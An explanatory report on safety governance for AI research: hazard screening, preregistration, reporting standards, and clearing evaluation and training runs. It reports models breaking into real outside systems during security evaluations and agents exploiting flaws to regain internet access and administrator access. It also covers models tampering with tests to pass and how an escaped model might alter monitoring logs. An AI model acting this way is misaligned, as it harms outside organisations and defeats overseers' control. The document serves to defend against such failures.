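Tiered screening is more developed in biology. *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives funders three steps. Funders apply them only to shortlisted proposals that have passed scientific review.

The first step is a rapid screen. A laboratory project goes on to a detailed assessment if it involves a pathogen with known epidemic or pandemic potential, a modification that could make a biological agent cause large-scale harm, or an agent whose potential for such harm is unknown. Other laboratory projects get only the standard safety and ethics checks.

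In the detailed assessment, the funder estimates how likely the harm is and how large it could be, and asks whether safer research could bring the same benefit. The research should go ahead only if the applicants can show that they will work safely, have minimised the remaining risk and expect substantial public health benefits soon, and that no safer route exists. The third step covers precautions, such as plans for handling sensitive findings before publication and for pausing the work and telling the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up.

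An AI laboratory could copy most of this structure. The plan to pause seems especially useful, because a model can turn out to be more capable than anyone predicted during screening. The triggers are harder to copy because AI researchers have no list of dangerous experiments comparable to biologists' list of dangerous pathogens. NTI hasn't finished its guidance for projects done entirely on computers and has left AI-enabled biological design to a separate framework.

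Some people in AI safety have suggested an ethics board to protect the AI models used in experiments. One reason is that models might have welfare. Another is that humans might someday want to make deals with a model that doesn't share their goals, which would be harder if researchers had a record of tricking models with false offers. The board would borrow practices from research on people, such as watching for signs of distress and asking for consent.

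Requiring a model's consent is difficult because a model that was scheming against its developers would have the most reason to refuse the experiments that could expose it. One compromise is to let a model refuse a small share of experiments, perhaps 1 percent. Requiring honesty toward the model raises a similar problem, since many safety tests fail if the model knows it is being tested. A narrower rule against offering deals that nobody intends to keep would restrict research less. A board that reviewed how experiments treat the model would ask different questions from a hazard screen. A laboratory that wanted both would have to run them separately, because an experiment can treat the model well and still endanger everyone else.

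Funders could also look at how a whole organisation makes decisions. In the forum post *Should AI Safety Funders Require Governance Documentation?*, WillPearson (2025) points out that funders ask applicants what they will research and how they will spend the money, but not how they choose their work, handle safety concerns or settle disagreements. WillPearson suggests requiring documents on these points, as regulators do for clinical trials and nuclear facilities, and building a shared library of objections and solutions.

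The library could help a small team learn from objections that others had already faced. But the post offers no evidence that the documents would improve decisions, and its author has not worked in the fields it uses as models. It also suggests that language models could cut the writing from hours to minutes, but a funder would then learn less from the documents about how carefully the applicants had thought. Even a good description of how a group handles safety concerns can't replace a review of the particular experiment it wants to run.

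### What laboratories have adopted

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a spring 2023 survey of experts on what the leading AI laboratories should do. Of the 92 people invited, 51 responded, about half of them laboratory staff. Forty-eight agreed that laboratories should assess risks before training a model, and three disagreed. All but one agreed that laboratories should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it.

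Such agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the statements' abstract wording raised the level of agreement. An expert could support risk assessment before training while imagining anything from a one-page form to a six-month audit. The researchers also chose the experts themselves, and probably favoured people they already knew. At the time, the team found no public information on whether any laboratory assessed risks before training.

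In 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation before frontier training continues, which is close to what the experts wanted. The company says it now reviews its models before internal use and again before release.

These reviews depend on a company's own model reaching one of two milestones. The marigold project would reach neither, since nobody plans to use or release the result. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether laboratories screen experiments like this at all.

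### Delay and missed harms

People usually complain that ethics boards delay harmless research and still miss dangerous research. Medical research gives some support to the complaint about delay. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green, Lowery and colleagues, 2006) describes taking a single observational study through ethics review for 43 clinics serving US military veterans. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months, and the responses were still inconsistent, ranging from exempting the study to rejecting it as too risky.

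Supporters of tiered review reply that most projects need only the quick screen. If the screen takes one day, a full review takes ten, and 30 of 100 projects need both, the average wait is four days, compared with ten if every project went straight to full review.

Stanford's first year fits this reply fairly well. The panel passed 25 of 35 small grants with comments and asked the researchers on the other ten, and on all six large grants, to respond. Every project still had to wait for the panel, and the institute had to add time to its grant schedule. Bernstein and colleagues did not publish waiting times.

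In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, Bernstein said he had expected complaints about red tape, but everyone who answered the survey was willing to go through the review again. Fifty-eight percent said it had influenced their project's design (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 77 percent). The respondents came from 23 of the 35 small projects, and a few had applied partly because of the review, so they were probably friendlier to it than most researchers would be. Bernstein and colleagues were also evaluating their own board, although they had outsiders conduct the interviews.

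There is less evidence on whether the board catches harmful projects. It eventually supported all 41 proposals from the first year. Perhaps the researchers fixed every serious problem, or the board was too easy to satisfy. The case studies give some support to both explanations. In a project on AI for satellite images, panel members objected that merely naming the risk of misuse "does not carry teeth", but they didn't require a reply. Another team wanted to build sensors that measure stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use for surveillance. The board accepted a commitment to explain the privacy features in every paper, which would not stop such an employer.

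The screen worked better on a later project. Stanford HAI (2024), in a letter to the US National Science Foundation, describes researchers who wanted a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. Examples in the board's form helped them see that somebody could use the tool to find poisons. The panel asked for stronger safeguards than the researchers had proposed. They consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists, and decided that existing guidance was inadequate. They then went back to the board, which began to develop a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

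By then the board had reviewed more than 160 proposals, and deliberate misuse had come up as a risk in 61 percent of the institute's projects. A screen that sent all of those projects to full review would save little time. The review tier has to depend on how bad the misuse could be and how much the project would add to what people can already do.

Tiered screening can also increase the number of missed harms. Suppose the quick screen flags 80 percent of dangerous projects, and full review catches 90 percent of those that reach it. Together they catch 72 percent (0.8 × 0.9), whereas full review of everything would catch 90 percent. The 20 percent that the quick screen misses never get a full review, so nobody learns how many there were.

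A laboratory can estimate how many of its low-tier projects are misclassified by sending a random sample of them to full review. If the reviewers find that all 60 projects in a sample belong in the low tier, the laboratory can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 5 percent of its low-tier projects are misclassified. This assumes that the reviewers would recognise a dangerous project, which is harder to test. The laboratory could test it by writing a few dangerous proposals itself and mixing them in with the real ones.

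## Committing to hypotheses, analyses and disclosure in advance

Once a reviewer has cleared a project, the team can preregister its hypotheses, methods and analyses in a dated public record. Readers can then tell which results the team predicted and which it found along the way.

Psychologists took up preregistration after many of their published findings failed to replicate. The Open Science Collaboration (2015), a large group of researchers, repeated a set of psychology studies and got statistically significant results in 36 percent of the repeats, compared with 97 percent of the originals. Much of the blame fell on researcher degrees of freedom, the choices in a study that someone could reasonably make in several ways. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, argues that experiments on AI models also need preregistration, because they involve even more of these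 choices and cost far less to repeat.

### How reasonable choices change a result

Take the team that wants to know how often a model cheats on programming tasks by tampering with the tests. Before it can report a number, it has to settle questions like these:

- **Model version.** Developers sometimes change a model without changing its name, so a team that reruns its test a month later may be testing something different.
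- **Prompt wording.** "Make the tests pass" may invite more cheating than "Fix the bug".
- **Sampling settings.** The main one is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is.
- **Retries.** If a model cheats on 10 percent of attempts and gets three independent attempts at each task, it will cheat at least once on about 27 percent of tasks (1 − 0.9³).
- **Parsing.** A script has to decide what counts as cheating. A model that only corrects a comment in a test file might or might not count.
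- **Exclusions.** Suppose the model refuses 20 of 100 tasks and cheats on 16. Its cheating rate is 16 percent if the team counts refusals as honest and 20 percent if it drops them.

Either answer to most of these questions is defensible, but choosing between them becomes a problem once the team has seen which answer gives the result it hoped for.

Suppose the team is testing a new training method that has no effect on cheating. A statistical test with the usual 5 percent threshold will still show a difference one time in 20. If the team tries five prompts, two temperatures and two rules for refusals, it has 20 versions of the experiment. If those are independent, the chance that at least one gives a false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent.

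Versions that share the same tasks aren't independent, which usually makes the chance lower than 64 percent. But a team with an automated script can try hundreds of versions in an afternoon. The team could correct for this with a stricter threshold. For 20 tests, a threshold of 0.25 percent each brings the overall chance back to about 5 percent. Readers can only check the correction if they know how many versions the team tried.

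This can happen without dishonesty. A researcher sees a strange result, finds something wrong with the prompt, fixes it and tries again, then stops looking for problems once the result looks right. With human participants, the cost of recruiting people limits how often this can happen. Standard AI benchmarks are cheap to rerun, but their questions and scoring are fixed. Vaccaro points out that behavioural experiments on AI models are also cheap to rerun, and researchers can change the questions and scoring between runs.

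### Anchoring in 2,430 versions

People's estimates of a quantity tend to move toward a number they have just seen, a bias psychologists call anchoring. Vaccaro used it to test how much an experiment's design can change its result. The usual index of anchoring divides the shift in people's average estimate by the gap between the anchors. If an anchor of 100 leads to an average estimate of 220 and an anchor of 500 leads to 380, the index is 160/400, or 0.4. Zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6.

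She combined nine models with three system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives), three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. This gives 2,430 versions of the experiment. The results ran from strongly negative, where the estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1, well beyond the human range. A researcher could choose three models from different companies because their results agreed, then report that all three anchor like people, and this would sound like a check on robustness.

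The simulation probably exaggerates the problem for a typical study. Some of the spread may come from real differences in how prone models are to anchoring. Each version also used only one question, so its result is noisier than an average over many. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor. She shows how far selective reporting could move a result but doesn't measure how often researchers report selectively.

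### The preregistration template

In Vaccaro's template, researchers commit in advance to the choices that are easiest to adjust later. The right-hand column here contains invented entries for the cheating study.

| Field | What the team records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Exact version and date of access, or the exact file for an open model | One dated version of each of two models, accessed in the first week of June |
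| Settings | Temperature, random seeds, and limits on length, time and retries | Temperature 1, one attempt per task, 30 minutes each |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction and example, and how the model gets any outside documents | Full text attached, no outside documents |
| Pilot history | How many prompts and models the team has already tried, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis | Six prompts on 20 other tasks; the team kept the one that models misread least |
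| Main analysis | The primary outcome, the statistical test and the rule for interpreting it | Difference in the share of 200 tasks with cheating, at a 5 percent threshold |
| AI graders | The grader's version and prompt, and what happens if it refuses or graders disagree | One dated model; a person settles unclear cases |
| Exclusions | The treatment of refusals and unreadable answers | Refusals count as honest; the team reports crashes separately |
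| Robustness | Every alternative model, prompt or setting the team will try | Two more prompts, with both results reported |
| Later stages | Rules for changing the design partway | If fewer than 2 percent of the first 50 tasks show cheating, switch to the harder set |
| Exploratory analyses | Questions on which the team makes no prediction | Whether cheating rises with task length |
| Sharing | Which outputs, data and code the team will release, and where | All transcripts and the scoring script, in a public archive |
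| Attestation | Confirmation that data collection has not begun | Name and date |

The pilot history is the most useful addition for AI research. A team that tried 15 prompts before settling on one may have done nothing wrong, since a first prompt is often confusing. But if it chose the final prompt because that prompt produced the expected pattern, readers should trust the result less.

The rules for later stages give the plan some flexibility. In one of Vaccaro's examples, a team will give the model more context if it scores below 20 percent in the pilot, and harder questions if it scores above 90 percent. The team can also depart from the plan for reasons it didn't foresee, as long as it discloses and explains the change.

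Some economists doubt that committing in advance is worthwhile. Horton and colleagues, who use language models to simulate people in economic experiments, argued that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be", since anyone who doubts the result can run another version. Vaccaro replies that the low price makes it easy to search for a flattering version, and that busy reviewers rarely run the alternatives themselves. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because it only lets others repeat the version that worked.

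### Whether preregistration works

Vaccaro cites three studies as early evidence that preregistered research reports smaller effects and more null results. The best known, by Scheel and colleagues (2021), found that 96 percent of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of Registered Reports. In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results.

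However, van den Akker and colleagues (2024), whom Vaccaro also cites, compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered. The preregistered studies didn't have fewer positive results or smaller effects, but they did tend to have larger samples.

One explanation for the difference is that outsiders review a Registered Report while the plan can still change, and its authors gain nothing by chasing a positive result. Posting a plan has neither advantage, and a vague plan leaves most choices open. A laboratory that wants the benefit should therefore probably have someone from another team read the plan before the run, and should commit beforehand to circulating the results however they turn out.

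Teams can also exploit a loophole that matters more in AI than in psychology. They can run the whole experiment in an hour, write a plan that matches the results and then attest that they haven't started. Vaccaro's attestation doesn't prevent this, though it makes being found out more embarrassing.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister a study to run on a model that doesn't exist yet. They settle their procedure on current models and register it together with a rule for which future models qualify. They then run the study on the first qualifying model that a company releases. The rule must be precise enough for an outsider to apply, for instance by naming the model families and a maximum price. It must also cover cases where a company discontinues a family or launches a new one.

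They tested this on two questions to which they knew the answers. In one, models looked for AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020, when people presumably wrote all of them. In the other, models judged which of two days of eating had fewer calories, and should have picked the later day about half the time. The researchers ran 11 combinations of prompts and settings on models from four companies. Whenever a combination produced a false effect on one model, they checked whether it also did so on the next. It did not in 73.9 percent of cases for the reviews and 72.7 percent for the diets.

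The diet figure is weak evidence that a deliberately tuned prompt will fail on a new model. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect when the later day won at least 53 out of 100 comparisons. A model guessing at random would reach that threshold about 31 percent of the time, so about 69 percent of lucky results would disappear on the next model by chance alone. Blocking lucky results is still worthwhile, but the reviews are better evidence about tuned prompts, because chance in sampling the reviews can't produce the false effect there.

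They also preregistered their own test, to be run on the first qualifying model released after they registered the plan, which was Grok 4.20. Of the seven combinations that had produced a false effect on the preceding model, six did not produce one on Grok 4.20.

This method suits studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument, for example to grade thousands of transcripts. It works poorly for much safety research, because a team that needs to know whether its current model cheats can't wait for the next one, and testing that model wouldn't answer the question.

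### A wider code for safety research

Preregistration is one duty among several in Navaie's code. Its eight principles ask researchers to do the following:

1. **Transparency.** Register hypotheses and release code, data and evaluation tools, or list what they are holding back and why.
2. **Full reporting.** Include failures and null results, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and any special access to a model that outsiders lack.
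3. **Proportionate claims.** Match the strength of a claim to measured evidence, with at least one check of its robustness.
4. **Independent verification.** Get an outside team to try to reproduce or break any major safety claim.
5. **Stewardship.** Keep data, code and models in permanent, versioned archives, with enough detail for others to use them.
6. **Scepticism.** Make red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) the default, and publish the critiques.
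7. **Uncertainty.** Keep a list of assumptions, known unknowns and ways the claim could fail, including what evidence would refute it.
8. **Decision relevance.** Say what the result does and doesn't imply, and when people should stop relying on it.

A reviewer scores each principle 0 if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partly present and 2 if the paper meets a written threshold. When in doubt, the reviewer gives the lower score. The code needs some tidying because its main list and scoring sheet describe the eighth principle differently. The list calls it "epistemic hygiene", meaning habits such as labelling speculation clearly, so a reviewer using the list would look for different things than one using the scoring sheet.

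Navaie doesn't expect every project to meet all eight. The requirements grow with what people will use a claim for:

| Tier | Type of claim | Minimum requirements |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Early ideas and hypotheses | Label conjecture, list uncertainties, disclose conflicts of interest |
| T1 | Results that guide further research | A preregistration or analysis plan, full reporting, materials for replication |
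| T2 | Claims that a method reduces catastrophic or deceptive failures | Outside replication or adversarial testing, a red-team report, an audit of the uncertainties |
| T3 | Claims that somebody uses to justify deployment or policy | All eight principles, unless a documented hazard exception applies |

These tiers don't depend on how hazardous the experiment is. Training a model to say "marigold" is harmless, so it gets a light hazard screen. But if a company cites the resulting detector as a reason to release a powerful model, the claim belongs in T3.

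The evidence for the code is still limited. The ten-paper pilot, which found no independent verification, had only one coder. Only the three papers on red-teaming and safety evaluation and the one on robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, so the 40 percent rate depends heavily on how many papers of those kinds Navaie included.

Navaie had preregistered a larger study, with at least 30 papers and two coders. The public preregistration lets readers see how far the pilot falls short of that plan. Navaie describes the full study as in progress, and its results don't seem to be public yet.

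In a separate audit, Navaie scored eight influential alignment papers, and a second person scored three of them. The two agreed on 83 percent of the 24 pairs of scores, with a weighted kappa of 0.79. Kappa discounts agreement expected by chance, and the weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. This is good agreement, but three papers are too few to show that other reviewers would agree as closely.

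All eight papers scored zero on uncertainty accounting. Navaie writes that independent verification also scored near zero in every group of papers, but in the published averages three of the four groups scored between 0.75 and 1 out of 2. A score of 1 can mean strong internal checks but no outside check, so Navaie may still be right that papers lack independent verification. Neither exercise tested whether papers that follow the code are more reliable, which Navaie leaves to later studies.

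### Reporting dangerous-capability tests

Developers of the most capable models publish model reports, which describe tests for dangerous abilities such as helping somebody make a biological weapon. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting these tests. Its first version covers chemical and biological benchmarks. Drafts received comments from 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies.

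STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

- the threat that the test concerns
- how its designers wrote and scored it
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- the model's results
- the comparison with people or other models
- the interpretation

A report can satisfy each criterion fully, partly or not at all. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to any one report.

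STREAM mostly covers what developers disclose after a test, but parts of it reward them for committing beforehand. Developers are asked to report which scores would suggest a dangerous ability or rule one out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. They are also asked what evidence would have changed their overall conclusion. In one of McCaslin and colleagues' examples, a developer registers that a score below 60 percent, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill at laboratory troubleshooting. A higher score would call for more testing. Without that commitment, the developer could see a score of 65 percent and then decide it was reassuring.

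McCaslin and colleagues designed their standard to assess only reporting, so a report could meet every criterion and still describe a badly designed test. The standard is meant to give outsiders enough detail to find such flaws themselves.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) used it to score the spring 2025 reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On each report's best-reported test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Claude report 11 of 23 and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Together, the best examples of each practice from the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight.

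Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a virology test, which suggests no progress. It had used an easier multiple-choice version. On the harder version that the test's designers recommend, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35.
- Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, the model was ahead on three of six tests and plausibly level on the other three. In one of those comparisons, the experts had taken a harder version of the test than the model.

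No report met the other seven criteria. None gave an example question, described in full how the testers drew out the model's abilities, or stated concretely what evidence would have changed its conclusions.

All three researchers helped write STREAM, so they were applying their own standard. They reduced the scope for bias by having two people score most tests separately and by inviting the companies to comment. The reports came out before STREAM, so the scores describe ordinary practice and can't show whether the standard improves it. Reporting on newer models may be better.

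A developer might object that it judges risk from all the evidence together and can't name a decisive score in advance. Reed and colleagues suggest that such a developer publish an indicative set of results that would raise its concern, and openly revise the set as it learns more. This seems a modest request, since OpenAI already sets indicative thresholds internally and Anthropic publishes thresholds for individual benchmarks.

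### Exploratory research

Much safety research begins when somebody notices a model behaving unexpectedly, and researchers would miss many of the most important findings if they had to predict them all. Vaccaro argues that preregistration only requires them to label exploratory work as exploratory. They can still publish an unexpected finding and then test it in a preregistered follow-up. Navaie's T0 tier similarly requires little more than clear labels.

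The reply is convincing for claims about how often something happens. Suppose a team tries 500 prompts and finds one that leads a model to delete evidence of its own mistake. The team has shown that the model can do this, and a plan written in advance would not have made that finding more certain. It hasn't shown that the model tends to do this, but most readers will think it has if the paper presents only the successful prompt. The team should report all 500 attempts. It could then write down a prediction and test it on fresh tasks. The low cost that Horton and colleagues cite as an argument against preregistration makes this second step practical.

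If reviewers take the label "exploratory" to mean weak, researchers would be tempted to invent a prediction for everything, and their plans would become vague enough to fit any result. A laboratory could avoid some of this by requiring preregistration only for claims it will use in a decision.

### Hazardous information

Openness can conflict with safety. A full plan for testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons might help someone who wants to build them. Publishing test prompts also has a drawback specific to AI, because the next model may be trained on the prompts before it is tested.

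Researchers can commit to a plan without publishing it. Some registries let a team keep a dated plan private for a time. A team can also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that would no longer match if the file changed. When the team releases the plan, readers can confirm that it is the original.

For other research materials, Navaie proposes a disclosure ladder with four levels:

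- **L0:** The team publishes its code, evaluation tools and results, and whatever data the law allows.
- **L1:** It publishes them with the dangerous parts removed, such as the details of an attack, and records why.
- **L2:** It shares the sensitive material only with vetted outsiders, who can try to replicate or break the result.
- **L3:** It announces now that the material exists and why it is holding it back, and releases it once the risk has fallen.

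Without some control, a team could label any embarrassing result as hazardous. Navaie therefore requires a committee to approve each restriction. The committee includes the principal investigator, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one external expert. It records who could misuse the material and how, and how likely and how bad the harm would be. It also records whether redaction or restricted access would be enough, which level applies and when it will review the decision. A public log lists the committee's members and the type of material, and anyone can challenge the restriction. A new committee considers the challenge, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

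The principal investigator's seat on the committee is a weakness, because that person has the most to gain from hiding a bad result. It would be safer to let the investigator give evidence but not vote.

STREAM lets a developer give sensitive details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, instead of publishing them. The developer gets credit for the criterion if that body confirms in the model report that it has seen the details. Readers still can't check the details themselves, so they have to trust that the body is competent and independent of the developer.

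Most of a preregistration contains nothing dangerous. Navaie compares this to how pharmaceutical companies publish trial protocols and side effects without revealing how to make the drug. An AI developer can keep its biology test questions secret while publishing how many there are, how it will treat refusals and what score would lead it to delay a release.

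## Clearing an evaluation or training run to start

The last pause point before a run covers the machine, its connections and the people on duty, because a team with an approved project and a dated analysis plan can still start its run on a machine connected to the wrong network. A short checklist is enough for most evaluations. A large training run also needs a written argument, because it can last for weeks and the model changes during that time.

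In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during security evaluations. Their accounts of what went wrong are the best evidence so far of what a clearance has to cover.

### Checking the environment

Many security evaluations are capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. The model will attack anything it identifies as a target, so the team needs to know which systems the model can reach.

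The team should test the environment's network access instead of asking the person who set up the network. One way is to use a probe, a small program that runs inside the environment with the same permissions as the model and tries to contact a server the team owns. If the environment should be closed and the probe reaches the server, the run doesn't start. The probe should also run during the evaluation, since somebody may change a setting halfway through. Staff then compare the result with the model's prompt, their own instructions and any agreement with an outside partner, all of which should describe the same network.

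Fictional targets need a separate check because an invented company may share its name with a real one. Web addresses ending in .test or .example are safe because the internet's standards body has reserved those endings, so nobody can register them. Invented names for software packages usually aren't reserved, so someone has to look them up on the day of the run.

The team also needs a person on duty who can stop the run without asking permission, and a record of the configuration it actually used. Such a record might look like this for one exercise, with invented entries:

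| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment | Fingerprints of the machine image and the network rules |
| Measured network access | Probe failed on all 12 routes at 08:50; repeats every hour |
| Statements about the network | Full prompt and partner agreement attached; both match the probe |
| Targets | Three invented machines, all with .test addresses |
| Model | Exact version, with its cyber safeguards switched off |
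| Stopping | Names of the person on duty and a deputy; a trial stop took 20 seconds |
| Limits | Six hours per task; the model may report that it is stuck and finish early |
| Setup | The person at each organisation who confirmed the network setting |

The measured network access is the most important entry. A record of the intended setting would only repeat what everybody already believed.

### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

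Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that helps it run security evaluations, left an evaluation environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's prompt described the environment as a simulation with no internet access. Its model Claude therefore treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise, according to an explanation from Anthropic quoted in Willison (2026).

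The false prompt made the open network more dangerous. A model that treats every system it can reach as a practice target has little reason to stop when it reaches a real company's. Listing the permitted addresses in the prompt and ruling out all others would be safer, because that instruction stays correct even if the network is open by mistake.

After OpenAI disclosed its own incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes as runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. Anthropic found three incidents involving six runs, four of which affected the same organisation.

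The count of six was incomplete. Anthropic had searched the transcripts in which it believed internet access was possible. In August, while assembling material for METR, which evaluates AI models, it found another set with access. It scanned these too and identified a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, the same partner had built the evaluations in all four incidents.

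If every run record had included a measured network state, Anthropic could probably have found the connected runs with a database query. Instead, it had to rely on what people believed about each run, and a mistaken belief had caused the incidents.

Kelly reports in *Anthropic Audited 141,006 Eval Runs* that Anthropic later changed its rules for partners, publishing security rules on 31 August for outside evaluators of its models.

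### Why sampling runs would have missed it

A laboratory that can't read every transcript might read a random sample. Suppose Anthropic had read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs. The chance that the sample included at least one of the six affected runs is

1 − (1 − 1,000/141,006)⁶ ≈ 4 percent.

To have a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of the three incidents, Anthropic would have had to read about 55,000 runs, or 39 percent of the total. A sample of 1,000 runs that caught one incident would almost certainly have missed the other two. The chance that 1,000 runs include at least one from each incident is about one in 700,000.

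A sample of 1,000 runs with no problems would also have been falsely reassuring. By the rule of three from the first section, it would show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 0.3 percent of runs have a problem, which still allows for more than 400 problem runs among the 141,006.

Checking configurations works better because the fault is present in every run that uses the environment, even when the model does nothing wrong. If those 141,006 runs had used 200 different environments, 200 probes would have covered every run. But a team should probe at the start of each run, because two environments with the same settings file can still end up on different networks. A probe takes seconds, so the team doesn't need to sample.

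Goryachev (2026) reports on his own website that Anthropic later recreated this kind of misconfigured environment and that Claude Mythos 5 took harmful real-world actions in 82 percent of capture-the-flag runs. If this second-hand figure is right, harm may have been rare in the original runs because few combined an open network with a task that led the model outside the test environment, and many may also have used less capable models. Either way, a laboratory can't count on the model to behave well if the network is misconfigured.

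Laboratories still need to read samples of runs, because a probe can't show how a model behaves with the access it is meant to have.

### OpenAI's unknown software flaws

A network probe would probably not have prevented OpenAI's incident. OpenAI had not enabled internet access or communication between agents in many of the environments involved, but the agents gained both by exploiting flaws in shared software, some of them previously unknown. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

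No checklist can include a flaw that nobody has discovered. But OpenAI's account also describes several failures that a better procedure might have caught.

The first failure was that a team did not pass on what it knew. In late May, one internal team saw an agent exchanging messages without permission and found some instances of forbidden internet access. On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, but the people leading the response did not know about the messages or understand their significance. They fixed the problems they could see and rebuilt the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. By 8 July the agents had regained internet access. OpenAI's monitoring did not flag their activity until 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack.

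Restarting after an incident should require a new clearance, with a higher bar than the original. The team should explain what caused the problem and ask other teams whether they have seen anything similar. If nobody can explain it, the team could restart with a less capable model, or with a few closely watched runs.

The choice of tasks also contributed. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. These 198 made up 22 percent of the tasks but 93 percent of those the agents discussed on their improvised message board. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up and that some took greater risks the longer they worked. This is why the record above includes a time limit and lets the model report that it is stuck. Evaluators may want unsolved tasks to leave room to measure progress, but they can include fewer of them and watch those runs more closely.

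Some people objected at the time, although the warning signs are easy to see in hindsight and a large laboratory must see many odd results that lead nowhere. *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted by The Straits Times, describes two employees who warned executives about security months before the attack. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the company could release its models on time.

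### Who can stop the run

Those employees could raise an alarm but not stop the tests. OpenAI has since given its staff clearer instructions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system that continuously checks model activity and is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern. If the alert is about a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the responsible teams have another 30 minutes to establish that it is false. If they can't, they must pause the activity. This monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

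Under those rules, a model could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. Nearly all of that hour is for people to notice the alert and decide what to do, because the shutdown itself is much faster. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November OpenAI could halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order, using a control that doesn't depend on each project having its own off switch.

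A laboratory could save most of that time by stopping the run first and investigating afterwards. If a run had ten false alarms a week and each one stopped it for half an hour, it would lose five hours out of 168, or 3 percent. That loss seems reasonable for a run in which a model with reduced safeguards is practising attacks, but it may not be for a harmless run with frequent false alarms.

### Live internet access on purpose

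Evaluators sometimes want a model to have live internet access because a simulated internet may not show how the model would behave on the real one. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately used live access in 122 runs and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions.

The institute knew about the connection, so this was neither a misconfiguration nor an escape. A probe would only have confirmed that the access worked. The clearance for a run like this has to specify which sites the model may visit, what it may do there and which actions would end the run. It should also name who will monitor the run, because the model can reach real people and organisations from the start.

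Reading transcripts is far more useful here. At most 19 of the 122 runs (16 percent) contained an unsanctioned action, assuming that each action belonged to a single run. If 19 runs did, a random sample of 20 would include at least one of them about 98 percent of the time. But a small team could read all 122, so there is little reason to sample.

An unsanctioned action isn't necessarily harmful, so the 16 percent can't be set against Anthropic's six runs to say whose models behaved worse.

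OpenAI took a stricter position on training in November, writing that the responsible approach for now is to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of its closed environments to test the barriers.

### Building a safety case for a training run

Training is harder to clear than evaluation because training changes the model. Safety cases are usually about deploying a system, and before a training run that system doesn't exist yet. Buhl and colleagues argue that developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, and they define development to include training.

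A safety case has a claim, an argument that breaks the claim into steps, and evidence for each step. Suppose a laboratory wants to spend three weeks using reinforcement learning to make a model better at writing software. Its claim might be that the model will not harm any system outside the training cluster during those three weeks. The argument could look like this:

| Step | Evidence | What would undermine it |
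|---|---|---|
| The model can't reach outside systems | Probe results; a week of attempts by another team to break out | A newly discovered flaw in the software |
| If it did, staff would notice and stop it in time | Trials with staged escapes; tests of the stop control | Escapes unlike the staged ones |
| Training doesn't reward it for trying | A review of the tasks for ways to cheat; rates of cheating in each saved copy of the model | Cheating that the review can't recognise |

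The last column helps a reviewer find the weak points. It also gives the laboratory a list of events that should reopen the decision.

The safeguards must not all depend on the same thing. Suppose containment fails in one run in 100 and monitoring misses one escape in ten. If these failures are independent, a model escapes unnoticed in one run in 1,000. But a model that took control of the cluster might also alter the logs that the monitor reads. If altered logs hid half of all escapes, the chance of an unnoticed escape would be 0.01 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about one in 180. A safety case should take this possibility seriously, because OpenAI's agents gained administrator access to one of the company's research clusters in July.

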